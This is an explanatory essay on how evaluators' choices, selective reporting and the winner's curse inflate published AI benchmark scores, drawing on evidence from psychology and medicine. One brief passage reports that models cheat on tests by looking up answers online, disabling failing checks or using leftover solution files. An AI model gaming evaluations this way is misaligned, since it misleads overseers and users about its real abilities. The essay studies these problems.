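# Researcher degrees of freedom and selective reporting in published AI evaluation results

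## How an AI evaluation score is produced and where choices enter

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most published results come from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a set of test data and a metric that a research community shares to compare models on a task. The metric reduces the system's answers to one number, such as the percentage that are correct. Companies publish these numbers when they launch a product, and researchers cite them as evidence that a new method works. Lawmakers have started to use them too. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk.

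A benchmark supplies the questions and correct answers, but the evaluator decides nearly everything else, and most of those decisions have more than one reasonable option. If the evaluator makes them after seeing results, or publishes only the best of several results, the published score overstates the system's performance.

### One score from start to finish

Suppose a company has trained a new language model and wants to publish its score on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each.

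The company first chooses which model to test. Developers often train or tune several variants before release, and many current models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer. Testing the strongest variant at the highest reasoning effort gives an idea of what the technology can do, but testing the version that most customers will get is just as defensible.

The next choice is which benchmark to use and which of its items to run. The company could have picked a different science test, and evaluators do not always run every item in a benchmark. Epoch AI, an independent research institute, reports in its essay *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the test infrastructure. It is reasonable either to leave out the 23 missing problems or to count them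 as failures. A hypothetical model that solved 334 problems would score 70.0% under the first rule and 66.8% under the second.

The prompt is the text that presents each question to the model. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompts. One tells the model to think step by step. Another also specifies the exact wording of the response's last line, and a third asks only for a letter. Some libraries first give a general instruction ("You are a helpful assistant"). An evaluator can also include a few worked examples or change the order of the four answer options.

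The same libraries have different defaults (0, 0.5 and 1.0) for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. Epoch AI keeps whatever default each model's provider has set.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so evaluators usually run each question several times and must decide how many. Epoch AI gives 8 to 32 runs as the usual range for GPQA-Diamond, but used four in one of its own experiments to save money. Evaluators must also choose how to combine the attempts. They can average the scores, grade the model's most frequent answer, or use pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. If a model has an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its expected average score on that question is 50%, while its chance of passing under pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Both scores are valid,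 but they measure different things, so a table that mixes them is misleading.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and submits its answers. Multiple-choice tests hardly need one, but programming tests and other tests of AI agents depend on it. An evaluator can run every model in the same plain harness, which makes the comparison clean, or run each model in the product its developer built for it, which comes closer to showing what the model can do. Epoch AI considers the choice of harness the most influential one on SWE-bench Verified, and warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

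Some choices are in the infrastructure used to run the evaluation, where few readers would look. Agents work inside a container, a sealed-off environment with a memory limit. Engineers at Anthropic found that if the limit leaves no headroom, a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, uses a system that tolerates such spikes. When a model's weights are public, several companies may offer it online, and some of them cut off long answers.

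The evaluator then has to extract the model's answer. Some use a parser, a small program that searches the model's text for a pattern such as "Answer: C". A correct answer in the wrong format counts as an error under a strict parser but not under a lenient one. Other evaluators have a second language model read the response. Others ignore the text and compare the probabilities that the tested model assigns to the four options, which is the default method in some widely used evaluation code.

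The evaluator chooses a metric. Mean accuracy is the obvious choice for typical performance, but an evaluator who cares about risk may prefer the worst case. Evaluators must also decide how to handle runs that crash, and Epoch AI has used two rules. In an experiment on model providers, it retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public results, it normally retries until no errors remain. Each rule suits its purpose, since the experiment was meant to expose unreliable providers.

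Finally, the company needs baselines, the earlier or rival systems against which it compares its own. It can copy a rival's published score, which probably comes from a different configuration (the full set of settings for one evaluation run). Or it can test the rival itself, perhaps with less care than it gave its own model. It also has to decide which results to put in the table. If it has thirty benchmark scores, it might print all of them or only the ten it thinks customers care about.

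A few options at each step can produce hundreds of configurations. Four prompts, three temperatures, two option orders, two parsers, three ways of combining attempts and two rules for failed runs make 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 288 configurations, not counting any variation in the harness or the baselines. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, built 26 configurations by varying only the prompt format, the option order and the scoring method, and all 26 appear in published evaluation setups. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen just before. Nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers made 2,430 configurations, enough to support opposite conclusions.

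These counts overstate the problem somewhat. Many of the 288 configurations would give nearly the same score, and Epoch AI notes that the prompt usually matters little for current reasoning models on a test as simple as GPQA-Diamond. Vaccaro, who focuses on behavioural experiments, also acknowledges that ordinary benchmarking leaves researchers fewer choices, because the test set and the metric are standard.

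### Four terms for what can go wrong

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices open to whoever runs, analyses and reports a study. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn introduced the phrase in psychology in 2011. Every evaluation has them, including one that reports the first configuration anyone tried, and bias enters through the way people use them.

Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out. A developer that publishes scores only for the benchmarks on which its model leads is reporting selectively, even if every score is accurate.

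P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, meaning that data at least as extreme would be unlikely to arise by chance alone, and then reporting that analysis. Strictly defined, the term fits AI evaluation poorly because many evaluations include no significance test. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks which found that at most ten ran evaluations several times or reported statistical significance. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is to keep adjusting the configuration until the score passes a rival's.

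Forking paths are choices that depend on the data seen, and they bias a result even if the researcher runs only one analysis. Imagine an evaluator who reads her own model's outputs, notices that the parser has rejected several correct answers, and fixes it. The fix is an improvement, but she might never have looked if the parser had rejected a rival model's answers instead. This biases the comparison towards her model. It is neither p-hacking nor selective reporting, because she produced only one final score and discarded no others.

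Selective reporting does not require an intention to deceive. A developer who tries fifteen prompts and reports the one that worked best may believe that nothing was selected, because trying the first fourteen felt like debugging. Vaccaro, who also uses an example of fifteen prompts, argues that such development is often legitimate but that readers still need to know about it, because the final prompt may have been chosen for giving the expected result.

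There is also a good reason to adjust prompts, since a model that misunderstands the instructions will score below its ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to refine their prompts and settings, but on different test items from those they report. It calls failure to use separate items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in the process.

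*Augur* (2026), which describes software for rehearsing how people might react to product and policy changes, shows a defensible choice made after seeing the results. It tested three models on 11 cases with known answers. Under a generic prompt, the models proposed actions outside the five that the software allows, and accuracy collapsed, to 0% for one model. Under the software's own prompt, the same models scored between 54.5% and 72.7% (six to eight of the 11 cases). The paper uses the second set as its headline results, arguing that the generic prompt had tested whether models kept to the output format rather than how well they judged. That reason is sensible, and readers can assess it because the paper reports both sets. If the paper had left out the generic-prompt results, it would still have contained no false numbers, but readers could not have assessed the choice.

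### Two other causes of inflated scores

A score can also be too high because the model's training data included test items, a problem known as contamination. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added later, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

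A model may also cheat by getting the points without doing the task. The International Network's guidance describes models that search online for benchmark answers, disable the checks that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment.

Contamination and cheating can inflate a score even if the evaluator fixes the configuration in advance, runs the test once and publishes everything. Selection by the evaluator can also inflate the score of a model that has never seen the items and takes no shortcuts. In practice, these causes are harder to separate. If a score drops on fresh test data (items or votes collected after the model and the configuration were final), the model may have memorised the old items, or the developer may have tuned the prompt to them. Re-running the old items in other configurations helps distinguish these explanations. If a model cheats, the evaluator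 must also choose whether to discard the affected runs, repeat them or count them as failures.

### Who evaluates, and what they can choose

Developers have the most freedom because they decide which variant to test, in which configuration, against which baselines, and which results to report. They also sell the model, and Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmark scores as part of corporate marketing, a way to attract customers and investors. On a test of dangerous capabilities, however, a developer may prefer a low score to avoid regulation.

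Academic researchers choose the benchmark, the prompt and the metric, and, if they propose a new method, the baselines it has to beat, but they can seldom choose among a company's unreleased variants. Their reward is publication, and Eriksson and colleagues quote a complaint that this "depends on numbers and little else".

Independent institutes and government bodies have no model of their own to sell. Epoch AI runs its tests with standard settings, such as an empty system prompt for every model, but the same settings may still suit one model better than another. Institutes also feel pressure to test new models soon after release, when the online services that supply the models have the most faults.

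Leaderboard operators rank many models under common rules. Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, bases its ranking on users' votes between pairs of anonymous models. An operator decides which models to admit, how many variants a developer may enter, and whether to publish the scores of withdrawn entries.

Readers can rarely check any of these choices. NIST's draft guidance for evaluators, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, was missing from 96.5% of the results. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported,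 the outsiders' entries included an average of 16.6% of these settings, while the developers' entries included none. The database may have missed some settings that evaluators did publish, so these figures probably overstate how much evaluators withhold.

Evaluators can make choices without disclosing them, but this does not prove that anyone has exploited that freedom. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs, found that most agreed closely, and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is reassuring for one simple benchmark, but it is weak evidence about agent tests, where the harness matters more, or about results that developers never published.

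No single kind of evidence shows both how far choices can move scores and how often people take advantage of them. Psychology and medicine, which met the problem earlier, show how large the distortion can become in fields with similar freedom. The mathematics of selection gives the expected inflation when someone reports the best of several results. Controlled experiments vary the configuration while keeping the model and items the same, so they measure how far a score could move. Checking whether choices moved a particular published score requires rerunning the evaluation with other prompts, fresh test data or properly tuned baselines. An audit of Chatbot Arena provides evidence on how often developers select among private tests, although the operator disputes its conclusions. Case reports from model launches can establish that selective reporting took place, but not how often it does. Tests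 of remedies such as preregistration (a dated public record of the planned test and analysis, made before the evaluator knows the results) can show whether scores fall when evaluators have less room to choose.

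## Evidence from psychology and medicine, and how far it carries over

Psychologists and medical researchers began studying selective reporting long before AI evaluators did. They also have kinds of evidence that hardly exist for AI, such as research plans that scientists filed before anyone knew the results. Their work shows how badly undisclosed choices can distort a literature, but AI evaluation differs enough from psychology experiments and drug trials that some of the lessons apply to it less strongly and others more strongly.

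### How far choices can move a result

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated researchers looking for an effect in random data that contained none. The basic experiment compared two groups of 20 people. A researcher who runs one planned test on such data gets a significant result 5% of the time, the error rate psychologists nominally accept. The simulated researchers had up to four extra freedoms, and a false positive counted whenever at least one of their analyses was significant. Each rate below comes from 15,000 simulated samples.

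| Freedom | What the researcher could do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Test either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size | Test after 20 people per group and, if the result was not significant, add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Control variable | Ignore gender, adjust for it, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions | Run three conditions, then compare any two or look for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
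| Outcome and sample size | | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and control variable | | 30.9% |
| All four | | 60.7% |

The combined rate is so high because the options multiply. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four ways of comparing conditions make 72 possible analyses of one experiment. Requiring significance at the 1% level lowers the rate, but a researcher with all four freedoms still gets a false positive 21.5% of the time.

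Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to produce evidence for an impossible claim, that hearing a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). This account is accurate but incomplete. The full experiment had 34 participants, some of whom heard a children's song instead. The researchers also asked ten other questions, including how much participants would enjoy eating at a diner. They checked the results after roughly every ten participants and had no rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was far from significant (p = .33).

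Neither the simulation nor the experiment measures how often psychologists do this. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many later articles nevertheless cited the paper to suggest that false positives are common in the published literature. The 61% applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms to look for an effect that does not exist. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how many researchers behave this way and how many of their hypotheses are true. On the first point, Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results. That figure covers only one practice and counts anyone who had ever done it.

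Even a single analysis can be biased if the choice of analysis depends on the data. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why. Let *y* be the data, φ the set of decisions about how to analyse them, and *T* the resulting test. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes *T*(*y*; φ), and the p-value is valid. One who tries several analyses computes *T*(*y*; φ₁), *T*(*y*; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead compute *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). These researchers run one analysis, but would have chosen a different and equally reasonable one if the data had been different. The p-value is then too small, because its calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

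One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Petersen and colleagues of men's arm size, social status and opinions about redistributing wealth. The researchers measured these opinions in the United States with questions from their Danish survey and found no significant result. Two of the questions correlated poorly with the rest in the American sample, possibly because they described a European style of market intervention unfamiliar to Americans. When the researchers removed those two questions, the result became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that the removal may make perfect sense, but they object that the researchers had no reason to consider it until they saw the data.

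Gelman and Loken acknowledge that it is awkward to criticize researchers for what they would have done with data they never had. They answer that a p-value is already a claim about hypothetical data, so anyone who reports one has to accept questions about what they would have done with different data.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, measured how much reasonable analysts disagree. They gave 29 teams the same records of red cards in professional football, covering 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees were more likely to send off players with dark skin. The teams' odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31 (1 would mean no difference). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant positive effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their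 prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the spread in results.

The organisers reported all 29 estimates, so no team needed a significant result to have its estimate published. The spread therefore reflects honest disagreement over method, and a less scrupulous analyst could have picked an answer from that same range.

### How often it happens in practice

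Medicine has better evidence on what researchers actually do, because ethics committees keep the plans of the trials they approve. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) compared the protocols of 102 published trials, with 3,736 outcomes in total, with the resulting articles. Two Danish committees had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. A primary outcome is one that researchers name in advance as the main test of the treatment. Of the 82 trials that defined one, 51 (62%) changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome between protocol and article, and none of the articles mentioned the change.

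The direction of the changes is weaker evidence of bias. They favoured significant results in 16 of the 51 trials, favoured non-significant ones in 14, and went both ways in 11. In the other 10, Chan and colleagues could not tell. Some changes may have had good reasons, and some protocols were vague. There is clearer evidence of bias in how fully the articles reported each outcome. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant measures of benefit as for non-significant ones (for example, a 71% chance rather than 50%). For measures of harm, the odds ratio was 4.7, with a wide margin of error. A later review, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, found a similar pattern, with odds ratios of about 2 for both benefit and harm.

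Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes out. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents showed that all 42 had. Asking AI developers about their unpublished results may be similarly unreliable.

The best-known field evidence from psychology comes from repeating experiments. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three leading journals, using the original materials where possible and plans that each team had publicly registered beforehand. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported positive results, 35 (36%) produced a significant result in the same direction when repeated. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have done so. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from .403 to .197.

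Selection would produce this kind of drop. Journals had mostly published the original studies because their results were significant, which favours results that overestimate the effect by chance, while the project reported every replication whatever its result. Results that had only just reached significance also replicated least often. Two of the 11 with original p-values above .04 replicated, compared with 20 of the 32 with p-values below .001. The research teams' experience had little bearing on whether a study replicated.

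### How much of this is p-hacking?

A failed replication does not prove that the original researchers did anything wrong, or even that their finding was false. The Open Science Collaboration acknowledges this, since an unnoticed difference in the participants or the setting can change a result. Some psychologists attribute most failures to such differences and argue that varied tests of the same idea are better evidence than exact repetition. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* describes this view but cites a contrary finding that effects the original researchers had supported with varied tests replicated no better than effects reported on their own. This finding is consistent with an earlier warning from Simmons and colleagues that each new version of an experiment gives the researcher a new set of choices.

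Replication rates can also be low without misconduct or hidden differences between studies. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, argue that the replication rate depends mainly on the proportion of a field's hypotheses that are true. For example, suppose honest researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, detect a real effect 80% of the time, and get a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If half the hypotheses are true, they will publish 400 real effects and 25 false ones, and about 76% of these will replicate if the new studies have the same chances of detecting real effects and getting false positives. If only one in ten is true, they will publish 80 real effects and 45 false ones, and about 53% will replicate.

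If half the hypotheses are true and researchers p-hack enough to double their false-positive rate to 10%, the replication rate falls only from 76% to 72%. If they p-hack enough to reach the 61% false-positive rate in Simmons and colleagues' simulation, it falls to about 48%. Mild p-hacking therefore affects the replication rate less than the share of hypotheses that are true, but severe p-hacking can affect it just as much. Readers can't determine from a replication rate alone which of the two is responsible.

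The replication rate also varies widely within psychology. In the Open Science Collaboration's sample, it was 25% for social psychology and 50% for cognitive psychology. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* gives a range of 36% to 85% across large replication projects in the field. Because the rate varies this much within one discipline, no single figure from psychology is a sound estimate for AI.

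### Counterparts in AI evaluation

The practices themselves are easier to transfer than the rates.

| Psychology and medicine | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Dropping an experimental condition | Leaving a benchmark out of the results table |
| Switching the primary outcome | Switching the metric, for example from average accuracy to pass@k |
| Adding participants until the result is significant | Adding runs until the score passes a rival's |
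| Trying different control variables | Trying different prompts, parsers or harnesses |
| Removing outliers or weak questions after seeing the data | Removing crashed runs or faulty test items after seeing the scores |
| Leaving a failed study in the file drawer | Withholding the scores of unreleased variants |

Dropping a benchmark is a close match. A reader who sees ten benchmark scores without knowing that the developer ran thirty is in as bad a position as a reader who doesn't know about the children's song.

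Metric switching is harder to identify than outcome switching. Chan and colleagues could identify switched outcomes because each protocol stated what the researchers had planned to measure. AI developers seldom publish such a plan, so an outsider who sees pass@k in a results table usually cannot tell whether the developer chose it before or after seeing the average accuracy.

The file-drawer problem is the loosest match. If a psychologist runs ten studies of an effect that does not exist and publishes the one that worked, the published finding is pure luck. A developer who trains ten variants and releases the one with the best score has chosen among ten different products, and the winner may be the best of them, in which case part of its lead is real and customers benefit. The published score is still likely to be too high, because the variant won partly by luck, but the error is smaller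 than in the psychologist's case.

### Where AI evaluation differs

Many AI results carry no significance test, so the 61% has no direct equivalent. But a psychologist studying an effect that does not exist has only a 5% chance of a publishable result before any p-hacking, whereas an AI developer often needs only a higher score than a rival's, and has about a 50% chance of getting one if the two models are equally good. The margins between models can easily be noise. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points from the choice of questions alone.

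On the other hand, some differences between AI systems are very large. Gelman and Loken observe that multiple possible analyses matter much less when real differences and samples are large and measurements are precise, whereas the psychology they criticise has small effects and noisy data. AI benchmarks also have a design advantage, because every model answers the same questions. The Open Science Collaboration suggests that cognitive psychology replicated better partly because its experiments more often test the same people under each condition. If a new model solves 80% of a large benchmark and its predecessor solved 30%, the evaluator's choices are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Changing the prompt did produce a gap that wide in the *Augur* test, but there the models had been failing at the output format. The evidence from psychology is most worrying for leads of a point or two,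 which often decide which model is called the best.

Ulrich and Miller's argument supports the same conclusion. A company that spends far more computing power on a new model than on the last one is testing a hypothesis that is probably true. An academic who proposes a small change to a training method may be working in an area where most ideas fail, and even modest selection there would produce many published improvements that are not real. Ulrich and Miller did not study AI, so this is an inference from their model.

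Repeating an AI test is often cheap. The Open Science Collaboration needed 270 contributors and about three years for its 100 replications, whereas anyone with enough computing power can rerun a public benchmark with exactly the same settings on a model whose weights are available. This removes most of the disputes over hidden differences between studies that have troubled psychology, and it lets researchers check directly whether published scores hold up. But the low cost also makes it easier for evaluators to try many variations and report selectively. A psychologist who wants another sample has to recruit more people, while trying another prompt on a multiple-choice test may cost a few dollars. Large agent tests are expensive for everyone, which limits both selective reporting and replication.

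Repeating an AI test may also provide weaker evidence than replicating a psychology study. Psychologists recruit new participants for a replication, so a result that depended on the quirks of the first sample tends to disappear. Running a benchmark again usually means using the same questions. If the developer chose a prompt because it happened to suit those questions, the score will be just as high the second time.

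Because AI researchers share test sets, selection can also happen across a whole field. Even if each group runs one honest analysis, the literature will be biased if only the groups with the highest scores publish. The football study illustrates how large this bias could be. If only the team with the largest effect had published, readers would have seen an odds ratio of 2.93, when the median was 1.31. Sharing also helps by taking some choices away from individual researchers. The trials that Chan and colleagues examined had a median of 27 outcomes each, while a typical benchmark has one or two standard metrics.

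AI developers sell what they test, as drug companies do, whereas psychologists want publications but rarely have a product to sell. Chan and colleagues found only weak signs that commercial interests make selective reporting worse. Companies were the sole funders of 31 of the 51 trials with changed primary outcomes and of 25 of the other 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The source of funding also had no significant association with the tendency to report statistically significant outcomes more fully. The numbers are small and come from one country in the 1990s, but they suggest that academic AI research deserves as much suspicion as company announcements, since the wish to publish seems to be enough of a motive for selective reporting.

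The larger difference from medicine is that most AI evaluations leave no protocol written in advance. Drug companies had to give the Danish committees a protocol before a trial began, and years later outsiders could compare it with the published article. Nobody can repeat this audit on AI evaluations without such a document, and preregistration, which would create one, is still unusual. Researchers who want to know what an AI developer left out generally have to find another party that kept the data, such as a leaderboard operator.

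Sometimes the tested system is no longer available. The teams that repeated psychology experiments could not recruit the same students, but they could recruit similar ones and use the original materials. A company that offers a model only through its own service can change or withdraw that model at any time, and an outsider who doubts the published score then cannot test the model that produced it.

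## Theory: how reporting the best of several results inflates a score

Every benchmark score depends partly on luck, because a different set of questions, or another run on the same ones, would have given a slightly different number. Anyone who computes several scores and reports the highest will therefore tend to report one that luck raised. Statisticians call the resulting upward bias the winner's curse. It can arise even when each individual score is right on average.

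### The size of the bias

Suppose a developer has *N* variants of a model, all with the same true accuracy μ, meaning the share they would answer correctly if the benchmark had an unlimited supply of similar questions. Each variant's measured score has a standard error *s*, and any two of the scores have a correlation *r*. The score of variant *i* is then

*X*ᵢ = μ + *s*(√*r* · *Z* + √(1 − *r*) · εᵢ)

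where *Z* and the εᵢ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Z* is luck that all the variants share, such as an unusually easy set of questions, and εᵢ is the luck of variant *i* alone. Shared luck raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on which variant comes first, and it averages out to zero. What remains is the largest of the *N* individual lucks. Its expected value, *e*(*N*), depends only on *N*, which gives

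expected best score − μ = *s* · √(1 − *r*) · *e*(*N*)

The value of *e*(*N*) is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly, so the first few variants cause most of the inflation.

For a benchmark of 500 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, *s* is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The best score then exceeds the true accuracy by the following number of points on average:

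| Variants tried | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it requires four times as many questions. On a test with only 198 questions, like GPQA-Diamond, reporting the best of ten independent tries would inflate the score by about 5 points.

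Tries are rarely independent in practice, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, as do repeated runs of the same model. For example, a model might always solve 300 of the 500 questions, never solve another 100, and solve each of the last 100 half the time. Its true accuracy is 70%, but only the last 100 questions can change between runs. The run-to-run standard deviation is therefore 1 point (equivalent to *r* = 0.76), and the best of ten runs gains about 1.5 points, instead of the 3.2 it would gain if the runs were independent. A further run on the same questions would remove that gain, but not the luck that comes from which questions are on the test.

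A high correlation shrinks the lead that selection produces, but it does not necessarily reduce the chance of coming first. If a developer's ten variants and one rival model are equally good, and all eleven scores are equally correlated, each is equally likely to be on top. The developer then beats the rival 10 times out of 11, compared with half the time with a single variant. Researchers who try 50 settings for their own method and one for a baseline give themselves the same kind of advantage.

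### Luck and real improvement

The formula assumes that the variants are equally good, which is the worst case. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same bias in business decisions, where managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value are disappointed on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the simulation and confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. When one option is much better than the others, it is usually chosen because of its true value rather than an error in its estimate.

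Real variants do differ, so picking the one with the highest score selects partly for luck and partly for ability. If true accuracies are normally distributed across variants with standard deviation *t*, the share of the winner's apparent lead over the average variant that is real is

*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²(1 − *r*))

Suppose ten variants are tested on the same 500-question benchmark, again with *r* = 0.5. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will score about 2.7 points above the average variant, of which 0.9 comes from higher true accuracy and 1.8 from luck. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the winner's lead will be about 5.1 points, with 4.2 from higher true accuracy and 1.0 from luck.

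On new questions of the same kind, the winner keeps its real advantage and, on average, loses what it gained from luck. Shipping the winner is therefore legitimate. The mistake is publishing the score used to select it as if that score were an independent measurement.

Even a real advantage can mislead if it is confined to one test. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories. A variant that is unusually good at the conventions of those projects would keep its lead on new tasks from the same repositories, but a company with different code would see little of it. A prompt that happens to suit a benchmark's answer format can mislead in the same way. Detecting this requires a different test of the same ability, not just new questions from the same source.

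A score can fall on a different test simply because the new questions are harder or of another kind. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks and found that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. Differences between the old and new images largely explained the drops, even though in theory years of reuse should have led to models overfitted to the old images. A lower score on new data therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone selected on noise.

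### Estimates from real benchmarks

Leaderboards produce a winner's curse even if no developer hides anything, because the top model is the best of everyone's entries. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, found the model that scored highest on that sample, and measured how far that score exceeded the model's score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the excess down to match the full benchmark's lower noise.

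The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks in the version used, to 3.86 points on a LiveBench test with 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, the estimate was 0.90 points. The formula gives a similar value, 0.88 points, for ten equally good systems whose scores correlate at 0.9, though the real entries are neither equally good nor equally correlated.

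To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The average discrepancy was 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it. Half a benchmark gives noisier scores than a whole one, so 2.38 points is about 1.4 times the inflation on a full leaderboard.

Inflation of less than a point matters because new records often beat the old ones by no more than that. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because the previous record was also a winning score and part of the inflation probably cancels. But the estimate covers only luck in the choice of tasks among published entries, and any private selection before submission would add to the inflation.

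Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied selection among prompts in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. Software can now write and test many prompts automatically and keep the one that scores best, a process they call adaptive benchmarking. They distinguish how well the winning prompt did on the questions used to choose it from how well the whole procedure, from search to deployment, would do on new questions. Readers usually want to know the second, but the winning prompt's score measures the first.

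They tested eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using two kinds of search software and four search budgets. For each combination, they took a shortlist of prompts from the search and scored each one on a separate set of questions. Reporting the highest score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search software. Their method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the questions, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. Its results were within 0.2 points of the reference on average.

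But most of that 1.0 to 3.1 points comes from the choice of reference rather than from luck. The reference is the expected score of a prompt picked at random from the shortlist, with slightly better odds for prompts that scored well. Under the settings used, a prompt that scored 40% was only about 11% more likely to be picked than one that scored 30%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt should beat it. Zhang and colleagues also compared each reporting method with how well its own way of choosing prompts performed on fresh data. By that measure, the highest score was off by only 0.22 points on average, about the same as SIREN.

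In this experiment, searching for prompts mostly found better prompts. The formula suggests that one reason is the high correlation between scores when different prompts are given to the same model on the same questions. Another is that the search software had no access to the questions used for the final scores. A developer who runs the search on the test questions has many more chances to select on noise, and this experiment did not measure that effect.

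### When the number of variants is unknown

To correct a published score with the formula, a reader needs *N* and *r*, but a leaderboard normally shows neither. It lists the model that a developer chose to submit, but not how many others the developer tried.

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal addressed a similar problem, that reviewers of a research literature cannot count the failed studies left unpublished in file drawers. His file-drawer number is how many such studies would have to exist to make the combined result no longer statistically significant. Suppose ten published studies have an average *z* of 1.5, where *z* is a result divided by its standard error. Studies are usually combined by adding their *z* values and dividing by the square root of the number of studies, which here gives 15/√10, or 4.7. At least 74 unpublished studies with an average *z* of zero would be needed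 to bring this below 1.645, the threshold for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Readers can then judge whether that many unpublished studies are plausible.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) apply the same idea to AI leaderboards. They take a model's published lead over a rival and compute how many hidden variants the model's developer could have tried before the lead stopped being good evidence.

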